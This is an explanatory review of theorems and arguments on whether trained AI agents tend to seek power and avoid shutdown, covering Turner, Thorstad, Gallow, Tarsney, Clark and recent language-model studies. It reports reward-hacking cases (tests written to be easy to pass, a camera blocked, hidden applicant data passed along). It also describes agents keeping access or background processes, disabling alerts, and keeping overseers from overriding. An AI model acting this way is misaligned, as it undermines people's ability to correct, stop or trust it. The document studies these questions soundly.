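Turner argues that training need not produce agents that want reward, even though it selects for agents that get a lot of it. Training selects just as strongly for anything that reliably goes with reward. For example, if the agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but they mostly want other things.

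The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* recounts that the writer Gwern disputed Turner's conclusion, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner limits his main claim to methods that don't plan with a model of the world, and agrees that AIXI, a theoretical agent that searches for the plan with the most reward, would aim for reward. In 2025 he qualified his claim further, saying he hadn't realised that a language model could already have thoughts about reward, learned from text, before reinforcement learning began, and that training might well strengthen those thoughts.

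The objection blocks the inference from "staying on is optimal for most reward functions" to "agents trained on most reward functions will try to stay on". It doesn't refute the training retargetability criterion, which is only about where trained agents end up. If the person with the button starts rewarding the agent for stacking books, training may produce a book-stacker instead of a rubbish collector, and neither agent has to care about reward. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training on different rewards could give capable agents different internal goals, and that most of those goals would favour seeking power.

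The researcher Quintin Pope remarked to Turner that an agent that doesn't care about reward might still want control of the button, to stop anyone from using it to change what the agent values. That would be power-seeking in the ordinary sense, and the agent would be doing it to keep valuing tidy rooms.

Turner's opinion of the two papers has fallen over time. When the paper with Tadepalli came out, he thought it might apply to realistic agents and was informative about decision-makers that care about things such as how many diamonds a decision leads to. He said the 2021 paper relied heavily on the mistaken idea that reward is the agent's target, and that the later paper relied on it less. He was still reluctant to publicise the later paper, because he had come to think that the usual worries about utility maximisation were subtly misguided. He later wrote that he had misdirected thousands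 of hours of his work on power-seeking theorems, and called both papers irrelevant counting arguments.

### Training on the next step only

If later rewards make staying on worthwhile, a developer could leave those rewards out of training. The rewards in the rooms beyond a hub would then not affect what a robot learns to do at the fork.

MONA, the training method in which the foresight comes from an overseer's approval, is a practical version of this idea. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings where an agent could earn extra reward by following an unwanted multi-step plan.

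In one setting, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and was rewarded if the program passed those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. In another, a model processed loan applications in two stages, and ordinary training taught it to pass along, in disguised form, information about the applicant that it wasn't supposed to use. The third was a simple grid world where the agent was meant to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and push in more boxes. MONA prevented the unwanted plan in all three settings without the overseer having to recognise the plan as a trick.

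Blocking the camera, like entering the robot's corridor, earns nothing by itself and is useful only for what comes later. The results are therefore good evidence that short-span training can remove an incentive to prepare for later gains. None of the three settings let the agent choose whether to be shut down, so the evidence about avoiding shutdown is indirect.

The overseer's judgement now has much of the influence that long-run reward had before. An overseer who approves of gathering information, keeping backups and asking for wider permissions will train an agent that keeps its options open, whatever its final task. If the overseer doesn't see why a preparation is useful, the agent will learn to skip it. For example, the robot switches itself off at the dock if the overseer doesn't know that the workshop exists, even when the workshop is worth 3,000.

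MONA also does not protect against tricks that fit inside a single step, and a step can be long. In the programming task, writing a whole set of tests was one step. If a developer counted a day's work as one step, training would be myopic from one day to the next but could still reward an elaborate plan carried out within a day.

Short-span training may also fail to produce an agent with short-span aims. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers agents that aim for the return on a single action instead of reward over a whole episode. It suggests that the single-action agents might be less likely to take over, while being just as useful because both kinds behave the same way in typical cases. This is an argument about possible motives, not an experimental result. It implies that a developer who looks only at typical cases can't tell which kind of agent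 training has produced.

In the robot's building, the difference could affect behavior later. An overseer gives 5 points for entering the corridor, and training produces a robot that drives out. The robot may have learned to choose whatever scores highest on the next step, or it may have learned the goal of being in the workshop. Either robot drives out every time while the overseer gives the points. If the points stop, the robot that chooses by the next score switches itself off, while the robot with the workshop goal still drives out.

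## What a count over permuted goals says about one actual agent

A developer about to deploy a single robot wants to know how likely it is to avoid being switched off. The counting theorems don't give that number. They give the share of rearranged goals that favour staying on, whereas the robot has at most one goal. To get a forecast, one also has to know how likely the robot's design and training were to produce each goal:

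chance of staying on = sum over all goals of (chance of that goal) × (chance of staying on, given that goal).

The theorems are about the last factor. If every goal in an orbit is equally likely and the robot always takes its best option, the share of goals that lead it to seek power equals the chance that it does. Otherwise the two can differ, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge in their footnote that some rearrangements may be more likely than others.

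How far apart they can be depends on how uneven the odds are. Suppose staying on has an n-to-one majority in every orbit, and no goal is more than r times as likely as any other goal in its orbit. Each goal that favours switching off then has at most r times the probability of a goal that favours staying on, and there are at least n times as many of the latter. So the chance of a goal that favours switching off is at most r/(r + n):

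| Majority for staying on | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 33% | 83% | 99.8% |
| 500 to 1 | 0.2% | 2% | 67% |

If a large majority of the permuted goals favor power-seeking, an agent's actual goal probably does too, even when some goals are moderately likelier than others. But training is meant to make some goals much likelier than others. A developer who trains a robot to deliver parcels to houses is trying to make that goal thousands of times likelier than the goal of delivering them to the bottom of a river, though both goals may well be in the same orbit.

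### An agent that wants to be switched off

Thorstad imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, so it shuts itself down. Swapping the 3 with the value of a state in one of the two rooms would make the agent go to that room instead, and most rearrangements of its values lead away from shutdown. But the agent acts on the values it actually has, so Thorstad calls the rearrangements motivationally inert, meaning that they don't affect what it does.

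Thorstad doubts the obvious reply that such an agent is a lucky accident, and that a slightly different design or training could easily have given it one of the many sets of values that favour staying on. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and it isn't plausible that he could easily have had those values the other way round. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 makes some crime the best option in 18 of the 24 ways of assigning the four values to the four acts, but it does little to make him more likely to commit a crime.

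Whether extra bad outcomes add risk depends on how an agent comes to have wrong values. Suppose it has to learn separately that each of 1,000 outcomes is worse than shutting down, with a 0.1% chance of getting each one wrong. The chance of at least one mistake is then 63%, and with 2,000 outcomes it is 86%. But an agent might instead learn one general lesson that covers all the outcomes, as Thorstad presumably did about harming people. If that lesson has a 0.1% chance of failing, the risk stays at 0.1% however many outcomes there are.

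Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that every goal compatible with training is equally likely, arguing that leading AI systems also learn general lessons. Under that assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would have at most an even chance of leaving an unattended albino snake alone, and that chance would shrink with each additional thing it could do to the snake, but systems that have learned what theft is don't behave this way.

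This is a convincing objection to treating the goals as equally likely. It is less reassuring about safety, because an agent can learn the wrong general lesson. The CoinRun agent, for example, learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Such a mistake can affect thousands of situations at once. Thorstad accepts that training may include too few shutdown requests and that adding more would improve safety.

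Designers' mistakes aren't random rearrangements either. Thorstad mentions a test environment in which an agent was rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Researchers built the environment to demonstrate this kind of failure, but a developer could make a similar mistake by accident, so Turner and colleagues reasonably warn that safe goals may be hard to specify. Still, the mistaken goal of having no visibly dry tomatoes is close to the intended goal of having watered ones. Shuffling the values of all possible outcomes would hardly ever produce that error. Forecasting such errors requires knowing how a measurement can go wrong, which the count leaves out.

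The real probability that an agent prefers to stay on could also be higher than the count implies. Few developers want a robot that would rather be off than do its job, so agents like Thorstad's should be rare among commercial systems. That is a good reason to expect most agents to prefer running, but it is based on what people want robots for rather than on the count.

### Dreamland

Enlarging a harmless part of the environment can reverse the count. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states he calls Dreamland. An agent there can move between any two states in one step, but it can never leave and can do only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either of the two rooms. The 2021 theorem then implies that, for most goals, entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as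 entering either room, at any discount rate.

The same thing happens in the robot's building if the off state becomes 998 different ways of idling. Counting the workshop and the library, the robot then has 1,000 options that it can continue forever. If their rewards all differ, idling is best in the long run for 99.8% of the arrangements of those rewards.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two bad options. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case developers could solve the problem by telling agents about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the states in Dreamland are and value them about equally. Thorstad has a lot of sympathy for this answer. But if thousands of idle states are no more attractive than one, it is hard to conclude much from the fact that shutdown is usually modelled as a single state.

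The best reply is that Dreamland is effectively a single state, unlike the outside world. A delivery robot's goal depends on which house a parcel reaches, but not on which sheep the robot has counted. If all 998 ways of idling share one reward, idling is best for only a third of the arrangements, as switching off was. The outcomes outside keep their separate rewards because the goals people give robots distinguish between them.

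Turner and Tadepalli do something similar in part of their Montezuma's Revenge example, where they permute the weights of four kinds of item instead of the rewards of individual screens. Adding a thousand screens with no items wouldn't change that count, because an empty inventory is never best when the weights are positive.

So we can keep the conclusion that agents tend to stay on if we assume something about which differences matter to real agents. But the theorem holds equally well for a description of the world in which the sheep matter.

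### If goals really were random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what would follow if the goals of a superintelligent agent, Sia, were random, leaving aside where goals actually come from. He draws the value Sia gives to each way the world could turn out independently, from distributions that are symmetric around the same average. He proves that in a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, however complicated their consequences.

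This is consistent with the result that the robot stays on for two thirds of goals, which holds only because the robot will later choose between the rooms using the same rewards. If it always turns left in the corridor, or tosses a coin there, driving out gives it a single prospect to compare with being off. When rewards are random and only the long run counts, driving out is then better than being off half the time. So a fixed habit at a later step can remove the reason for keeping options open now, even in an agent that looks ahead perfectly.

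Gallow finds that Sia tends to keep later choices open when she makes them herself. Suppose she is offered five different prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. She takes the first only if she values it most. If her values for the prizes come from the same distribution, she therefore waits four times out of five.

In many simple cases she also tends to keep her present desires, because a future self with different desires might choose something she doesn't want now. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that rational agents have this tendency, on the grounds that an agent who has abandoned a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal she still has.

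Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, which he proves for values that follow a bell curve. The expected value of an act with many possible results is an average over them, so it is less often extreme and less often the highest. This bias needn't favour survival. If Sia is very disruptive, the future may be less predictable with her in it, so protecting her life could leave more to chance than ending it.

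Whether survival keeps choices open also depends on the situation. In an example from Gallow, Sia chooses between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives the round, she gets the same choice again. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, and he argues that a Sia who picks a whole plan in advance and sticks to it will probably play. The example is artificial, since staying safe in ordinary life rarely means giving up all further choices.

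Even where a bias toward an action exists, the action may still be unlikely. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either. Similarly, Gallow says Sia might be somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening without being at all likely to do either.

### When more power is the likelier choice

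Tarsney also starts from random goals and is more favourable to the idea that agents would seek power. His random agent maximises expected utility. Its goals come from a distribution that makes all rearrangements of a goal equally likely, rules out no goal in advance and gives zero probability to valuing every outcome the same. Assuming that rearrangements are equally likely lets Tarsney prove results about probabilities. The count lacks this assumption, which it would need to serve as a forecast.

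For him, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. How strong the result is depends on what "wider" means:

- If one option offers every lottery that another does, plus at least one more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it.
- If the option extends the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.
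- If the option offers only a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, plus something more, the agent is at least as likely to choose it, but the two can tie.

Survival is an example of the simple inclusion at the top of this list, if we assume that a living agent could get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. This assumption is an idealisation, because people may react differently to an idle machine than to one that is off.

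The tie can arise even when the extra lottery is a real addition. Suppose action A gives three outcomes chances of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and action B lets the agent choose between chances of (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). B offers a relabelled copy of A's lottery and one more. But the agent prefers A whenever it values the first outcome above the second, which is true for half of the permuted goals.

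Most real options aren't related in any of these ways, because each makes some things possible and rules out others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which of the two a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof works for three or more outcomes. With ten outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it pick one outcome and make it three times as likely as each of the rest.

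An agent that is easy to please values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0. It gets 1 by ruling out the bad outcome and only 11/12 by boosting a good one. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0. It gets 1/4 by boosting the good outcome and 1/9 by ruling out a bad one. Permuting these goals doesn't help predict which option an agent will choose, because ruling out is better under all ten versions of the easy goal and boosting is better under all ten versions of the hard goal. The prediction depends on which kind of goal is more likely.

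This problem does not arise for an agent that could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can do everything it could do in any other position, so no expected-utility maximiser would prefer another position. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of getting such power.

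Whether an agent should seek absolute power depends heavily on its chance of success. Suppose we scale an agent's values so that its best outcome is worth 1 and its worst 0. It can keep its present prospects, worth v, or try for absolute power, which brings the best outcome with probability p and the worst if it fails. It should try if p is greater than v. At p = 0.95, every agent should try except those whose prospects are already worth 0.95 or more. At p = 0.1, only agents with prospects worth less than 0.1 should try. Tarsney thinks convergence may tell us relatively little in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power.

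He doesn't argue that actual AI agents will have random or nearly random goals. He points out that the forecast needn't be precise to matter, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

### From staying on to disempowering people

The fear behind the theorems is that AI systems might take control away from people, and avoiding shutdown is only part of that. Thorstad argues that if an agent were trying to disempower humanity, its resistance to shutdown would explain why people couldn't simply turn it off, but not why it was trying. An agent with more power in the sense Turner and colleagues use is better placed to achieve its goals, and those goals could be to benefit humanity or save the whales.

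An agent that wants more options doesn't necessarily want to eliminate people. Gallow suggests that a future without people might contain fewer choices, because other agents tend to force an agent to make decisions. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to countries, which can seek power without destroying all their competitors, partly because they may care at least a little about the people who live elsewhere.

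An agent can also prefer running to being off and still stop when someone tells it to. Thorstad's dog would rather eat the disgusting thing he has found on a walk than leave it, but he drops it when asked. An urgent request to shut down can also be evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, which gives an agent that wants to avoid the disaster a reason to comply. The theorems about optimal policies exclude this kind of learning, because the optimal policy already reflects everything about the environment and the rewards.

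In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers agents for which a request has no such value because they treat their goal as settled and see no benefit in being corrected. The chance that people will override such an agent lowers its expected success at any goal that takes time, unless the goal depends on the welfare of the people who can override it. This argument needs no assumption about how goals are distributed, so Gallow's results don't undermine it. Clark adds that a goal of human welfare rules out killing people, but not quietly making sure that the few who can override the agent never do.

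Clark agrees that an agent unsure of its goal can have good reason to defer to people. Much of the disagreement with Thorstad is therefore about which kind of agent developers will build. Clark also concedes that knowing the direction of the effect without its size "yields an incentive, not a prediction".

Whether one agent's power comes at other people's expense depends on how much they disagree. Tarsney describes friends ordering pizza who all like the same toppings and would go along with any other suggestion. Each has absolute power over the order, and nobody loses anything. When agents want different things and won't defer, one can get its way only if the others can't prevent it. Near-absolute power in a world of people with their own plans would almost certainly come at their expense, so the case where convergence predicts most would also be the most dangerous.

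### What there is to permute in a set of habits

All of these arguments depend on the agent having a goal that can be rearranged. Turner and Tadepalli require only a parameter that permutations can act on. In their examples, this parameter is the utilities of endings, the rewards for first moves or for screens, the weights of items or, in one case, a whole number. The robot that has learned "drive out, turn left" has no obvious such parameter.

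One could permute the habits instead of the goals. The robot needs a rule for the dock (drive out or switch off) and one for the corridor (left or right), which makes four possible sets of rules. Two of them switch the robot off and two keep it on, so the two-to-one majority for staying on becomes a tie. In the building with ten corridors, the robot can switch itself off before entering each one. Only one of the 1,024 ways to set those ten rules gets it to the rooms, whereas nine goals in ten favoured staying on for a far-sighted robot in the same building.

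Both counts are mathematically sound, but neither can be used to predict what one actual agent will do, because training doesn't choose rules by tossing a coin for each one or choose goals by shuffling rewards.

A neural network's weights are a list of numbers, so one could shuffle those too. Most shuffles would destroy what the network had learned. Others would only renumber the units in a hidden layer and move their connections with them, so the network would behave exactly as before. A layer of 100 units allows more than 10^157 such renumberings. There is therefore no reason to expect shuffling the weights to produce many versions of the same robot with a different aim.

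So for a policy made of habits, the count has no definite value until someone chooses what to permute, and the theorem doesn't specify which choice to make. This problem is more basic than some rearrangements being likelier than others. If the agent has a goal, one can adjust the count for how likely each rearrangement is, but for a bundle of habits there may be no meaningful count to adjust. A developer who wants a forecast would do better to train a number of robots in the intended way and record how many avoid the off switch in the situations that matter.

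Some learned policies may contain a part that works like a goal. Suppose the robot stores the name of its destination and can find its way to whatever place is named. Changing "workshop" to "library" or "off" would then redirect the whole run, and the stored name would be natural to permute. A developer could test for this by editing the name and watching where the robot ends up.

If the robot has no such part, the permutation has to act on something outside the finished policy, such as the reward function used in training or, for a language model, the instructions in its prompt.

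## Whether language-model agents meet the theorems' conditions

Anyone can change a language-model agent's prompt, so the prompt is at least one candidate for the theorems' goal parameter. But the theorems also depend on what options the agent has, whether anything besides its goal biases its choice, and whether the choice reflects where the run will end.

A company might ask a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads files, runs commands and reads the results. It can finish by stopping and reporting what it did, by keeping its write access, or by leaving a process of its own running in the background. The last two keep its options open.

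### A chatbot that can always write more

Turner and a commenter called Ofer argued online about a sales chatbot whose state is the text of the conversation so far. Perhaps none of its actions leaves more options open than any other. Ofer pointed out that if the text includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window, nothing the chatbot writes can change how many different things it can write next. The states then form a tree that branches equally everywhere, and if every state's reward comes from the same distribution, every state has the same POWER. Turner agreed and concluded that optimal policies have no particular tendency in this case.

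For example, if the chatbot sends three messages and picks each from a list of ten, there are 1,000 possible conversations, ignoring the customer's replies. Each opening message leads to 100 of them. If the conversations all have different rewards, each opening message leads to the highest-reward conversation in exactly a tenth of the ways to assign those rewards to conversations.

Ofer still thought the usual argument for power-seeking applied. The reward might be the money the customer pays, and some message might trick the customer into running a program that takes over computers and sends payments indefinitely. An optimal policy would send that message or do something at least as profitable. Turner replied that this was a claim about one reward function, whereas instrumental convergence is about most reward functions. He also thought Ofer had switched from a model of text to a model of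 the world. If nothing that happens can stop the chatbot from writing, it is in the same situation as an agent filling empty slots with strings, and most goals over strings don't favour any particular string.

Ofer's better argument used a log of every action the agent has taken, which can be added to any environment without affecting anything else. No two histories then lead to the same state, so if the number of available actions never changes, the environment becomes an evenly branching tree. It would be odd if a log that nobody reads removed an agent's reason to avoid shutdown. Turner accepted that the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears for most goals over states that include the log, but it remains for goals from the original environment, which ignore the log. He expected the goals people give agents to have that kind of structure. He also noted that, unlike a security camera, this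 log would keep recording the agent's choices after the agent was destroyed. Ofer agreed that where an agent can lose its influence, keeping it generally means having more POWER.

In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner answers a version of the objection in which a student writes about every action on a blog nobody reads. He argues that the modeller isn't free to add the blog, because the model is determined by how the agent encodes its observations and actions, together with the dynamics of the task. Someone who claims that Pac-Man's "game over" screen is really an enormous number of different states is making a false claim about the encoding.

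This reply works less well for language models, because their input normally contains a record of their actions. By Turner's standard, the coding agent does have the blog. His argument also assumes that the agent can see everything that determines what happens next, and the coding agent can't see files it hasn't opened. Turner and Tadepalli write that they don't currently see how to apply their counting theorem to partially observable problems with infinitely many states. A language-model agent working on real computers is closer to that case than to Pac-Man.

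### What the agent can lose

The even tree is still a poor model of the coding agent because the agent's text can end. The company can stop the session, the budget can run out, or someone can revoke the agent's permissions.

Suppose the agent has three steps, with ten possible actions at each. One of its first actions gets it two extra steps. Another gives up its write access, which leaves four possible actions at each later step. Another ends the session, and the other seven are ordinary commands. If each action has a certain result and every complete transcript has a different reward, the count is as follows:

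| First action | Complete transcripts it leads to | Share of rearranged goals for which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Get two extra steps | 10,000 | 93.3% |
| Any one ordinary command | 100 | 0.9% |
| Give up write access | 16 | 0.15% |
| End the session | 1 | 0.01% |

So a strong tendency to get more time and avoid ending the session appears once the agent's actions affect how much it can do later. The tendency would disappear if the company's software requested commands from the model for the same number of steps in every session and logged them even when nothing carried them out, because each first action would then be best for a tenth of the goals. Ordinary software stops calling the model when a session ends, so the version with losses is more realistic. A company could also restore the even branching by giving every session a fixed length and permissions that the agent can't change.

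The 93% figure is little reason for concern by itself, because most of those 10,000 transcripts differ in ways the company doesn't care about. If only the state of the code matters and the agent can fix the test in three steps, two extra steps gain it nothing. Ending the session before the fix would prevent the outcome the company wants, but ending it afterwards would not. For a task like this, there is a reason to avoid shutdown only until the work is done, whereas a goal such as keeping a website running has no point at which the work is done.

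### What to permute

Shuffling the weights would usually ruin the model, and permuting the training reward gives a result about batches of models instead of one agent. Training rewards also currently come from a narrow range. Developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which software checks whether a maths answer is right or a program passes its tests. A permuted reward might favour wrong answers, which no developer wants.

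The remaining parameter is the prompt, which can change what a model proposes. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, gave Qwen3 models 76 scenarios on topics such as shutdown and self-copying, adding one of two short suffixes. One suffix encouraged the model to finish its objective without interruption and keep control of the resources it needed. The other told it to be transparent and comply with overrides. Another model judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed a strategy such as avoiding shutdown. For the instruction-trained model with 30 billion parameters, 81.7% of answers did so with the first suffix and 2.8% with the second. For the base model of the same size, which had no instruction training, 60.0% did so with the first suffix and 25.4% with the second. Training a model to follow instructions seems to make the prompt much more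 effective at changing what it proposes.

But the suffixes are more or less instructions to behave this way. A test of the counting theorem would have to change what the task is about and check whether the agent keeps its options open without being told to. Hoscilowicz also collected one written answer per scenario, which is weaker evidence than a full run with tools, because a model might describe a plan it could never carry out or do something it would never propose.

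Some sets of prompts do meet the theorem's conditions. Suppose the company asks the agent to install a program on one of five machines, one local and four remote. Swapping two machines' names in the prompt redirects the whole run to the other machine, and the company might make any of the five requests. The agent must keep its network access long enough to reach a remote machine, so it keeps access for four of the five requests. This is harmless because the company wants the agent to use the network.

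Most sets of tasks don't include every task you could make by swapping outcomes. For example, a swap could turn "fix the test and leave the database alone" into "delete the database and leave the test broken". Few people would ask for that, so the permuted goal falls outside the set of allowed parameters and can't be counted in the theorem. If someone did ask, the model might refuse, and then the permuted goal wouldn't redirect it. The agent could still tend to keep its options open across the tasks people do give. Finding out would require surveying how many of those tasks it can finish only by keeping its access, money or running time.

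### A model that starts with a bias

Turner and Tadepalli's result for quantilizers, which sample from the best fraction of their options, assumes that every option starts out equally likely. Language models don't meet this condition. A language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people, and developers often train it further on examples of good answers, so it is already much more likely to do some things than others before it gets a goal.

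Suppose imitation gives the coding agent a 98% chance of stopping and reporting, a 1% chance of keeping its write access and a 1% chance of leaving a process running. As with Pac-Man's three endings, the values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. The agent ranks the outcomes by value and samples from the best half of its base distribution. Even if stopping has the lowest value, the other two outcomes fill only 2 of the top 50 percentage points and stopping fills the other 48, so the agent stops 96% of the time.

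| Sampled from | Chance of stopping if stopping is worth 10 | If worth 5 | If worth 0 | Goals that favour keeping options open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 100% | 98% | 96% | 0 of 6 |
| Top 3% | 100% | 67% | 33% | 2 of 6 |
| Top 1% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 4 of 6 |

The menu is as symmetric as Pac-Man's, with two outcomes that keep options open and one that doesn't. The base probabilities break the symmetry because they stay with the same outcomes when the outcomes swap values. The count doesn't change until the agent samples from less than the top 4%, and it reaches the full two-to-one majority below 2%.

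Reinforcement learning on a language model poses the same question in a different form. As Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, explain, developers commonly reward the model and also penalise it for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is a *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If training reached the exact optimum, the probability of each response would be proportional to

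(probability under the reference model) × e^(reward).

This is Boltzmann choice when the starting probabilities are equal, and Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers that case. The coding agent instead starts with a 98% probability of stopping and 1% for each of the other two outcomes. One of those outcomes becomes more likely than stopping only if its reward is about 4.6 higher, since e^4.6 is roughly 98.

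The agent's behaviour therefore depends heavily on the strength of the reward relative to the penalty. If the three values are 1, 0.5 and 0, the agent stops at least 95% of the time whatever the goal. If they are 5, 2.5 and 0, two of the six goals favour keeping options open, and if they are 10, 5 and 0, four do. The goals rank the outcomes in the same ways each time, so a developer can't tell from the ranking alone whether reward has overridden imitation.

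The 98% figure may not hold in unfamiliar situations. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies an ideal imitator that learns by watching trusted people. In a new situation, its observations don't settle what those people would do, so it must assign some probability to actions they would never take, especially simple ones. An agent trained for reward can then make those actions much more likely while incurring only a small penalty. Cohen and colleagues prove that once something unprecedented happens, there is a policy with nearly the maximum reward and a limited total penalty. The limit depends mainly on how simply one can describe the event and the goal. It doesn't grow with the length of the run, and extra training data tightens the constraint only extremely slowly.

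Uncertainty might change the coding agent's probabilities from 98%, 1% and 1% to 80%, 10% and 10%. Sampling from the top half would still favour stopping under every goal. But the agent would favour keeping options open under two goals once it sampled from less than the top 40%, and under four once it sampled from less than the top 20%. An amount of optimisation that is harmless on a familiar task can therefore change what the agent favours on an unfamiliar one. The proof is about an idealised imitator, though Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model, Mixtral, and found that it exploited simple behaviours to which the base model still gave some probability. They suggest using an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, but they had no practical way to test that.

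More reinforcement learning does not always mean more pressure to keep options open. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) scored successive versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on the same 76 scenarios Hoscilowicz used. The share of answers containing the relevant kind of reasoning was 25.0% after training on example answers, 46.1% around step 200 of reinforcement learning, and 11.8% in the final release. The peak is uncertain, because two judge models agreed on only 55% of the answers at that point. Still, a reward for solving checkable problems has no direct bearing on shutdown, so there is no particular reason for such training to push a model's choice about shutdown steadily in one direction.

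### Training an agent to accept shutdown

A developer can also train the agent to stop when someone asks. This makes it partly like the stubborn rule, which makes the same choice whatever its goal. Suppose that after a request the coding agent stops with probability d regardless of its goal, and otherwise picks its most valued outcome. It then always stops under two of the six goals and stops with probability d under the other four. If d is above a half, the agent is more likely to stop than to keep its options open under every goal, so the majority of goals that favored keeping options open disappears.

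The agent may still be unsafe. With d at 0.9 and all six goals equally likely, it ignores the shutdown request about 7% of the time, even though none of the goals favours ignoring it. A company that cares about shutdown would want to know the value of d, not just how many goals favour ignoring the request.

Deference in real agents probably also depends at least partly on the goal or prompt, as the effect of Hoscilowicz's suffixes suggests. It may cover only the situations that training covered. An agent that always obeys a message telling it to stop might turn off the alerts that would have led someone to send the message. Its obedience would then begin too late to matter.

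### Why choosing one token at a time doesn't show myopia

A language model produces text one *token*, or word-piece, at a time. It is tempting to conclude that the model must be myopic, but as with other step-by-step choice, this depends on what its scores include. Blondel and colleagues give an exact version of the point. They start with a model that assigns a reward to each token and chooses among complete responses, making those with more total reward likelier. They prove that a model choosing token by token can produce every response with the same probability if each token's score is

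its own reward + ln(sum of e^score over all possible next tokens).

The second term carries the value of everything that could follow. (A token that ends the response doesn't have this term.)

The robot's building can serve as an example if we count each reward once. A response is either "off", "corridor, workshop" or "corridor, library". The rewards are 1 for "off", 0 for "corridor", 3 for "workshop" and 2 for "library". The score for "corridor" is then ln(e³ + e²), or about 3.3, and the model starts with "corridor" 91% of the time. A model that scored only immediate rewards would start with "corridor" 27% of the time. Both models output one word at a time, so an observer can't tell them apart by whether they choose one step at a time.

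The proof assumes that the model can represent any set of scores. A real network can only approximate them, and computing them exactly would require working backwards from the end of every possible response. So whether actual models look ahead is an empirical question, which researchers have tried to answer by examining the models' internal activity.

Much of this work uses rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a model might write the next line word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end, or it might choose "rabbit" in advance and write towards it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls the first strategy improvisation and the second planning. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned. Candidate rhymes were active inside the model before it reached the end of the line, and altering them changed both the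 final word and the words leading up to it.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for both effects in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to write "an" before it can write "accountant". The largest model usually wrote "an", and the two smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the internal features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, which is good evidence that the coming noun affected the choice of article. The models found rhyming couplets harder. Changing the rhyme features could change the last word of a line, but the words before it didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better. Even the 14-billion-parameter model rarely planned several tokens ahead.

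Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that a model's internal state can contain information about a future word that the model doesn't use to choose that word. In the largest models of three families, they could predict the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break. They then replaced that state with one from a run with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme, up to 63% of the time. The other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, kept relying on the last word of the previous line. In ordinary prose, their probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did.

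Other studies found more evidence of planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports such evidence in 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, including changes to the words before the target. This partly conflicts with Hanna and Ameisen's couplet results. It conflicts less with Ma and Rui's results, because they tested whether models use information stored at the line break, and a model could prepare for a rhyme using information stored elsewhere. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) found in *Internal Planning in Language Models* that how far ahead models plan depends on the task. The models also kept information about correct continuations that they didn't use, though their predictions drew mostly on recent computations.

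Most of these models are much smaller than the leading agents of late 2026, and several of the abilities grew with size, so the models' limits shouldn't be assumed to apply to those agents. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may further encourage planning, because the model has to continue from its mistakes. In ordinary pre-training, the text supplies the correct next word even if the model has failed to prepare for it. They didn't test this hypothesis.

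An agent can also plan in the text it writes. If the coding agent writes "I will need write access in step six" and reads this back before each action, a later consequence can affect its present choice. The software around the model can add foresight too. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, agents based on LLaMA 3.1 8B answered questions by following links between facts. When they took the link that looked best at each step, they often started with a wrong link that looked promising and rarely recovered. Keeping several promising paths helped only a little, but simulating where the links led helped much more. When the experimenters forced the correct first step, the methods performed about equally well.

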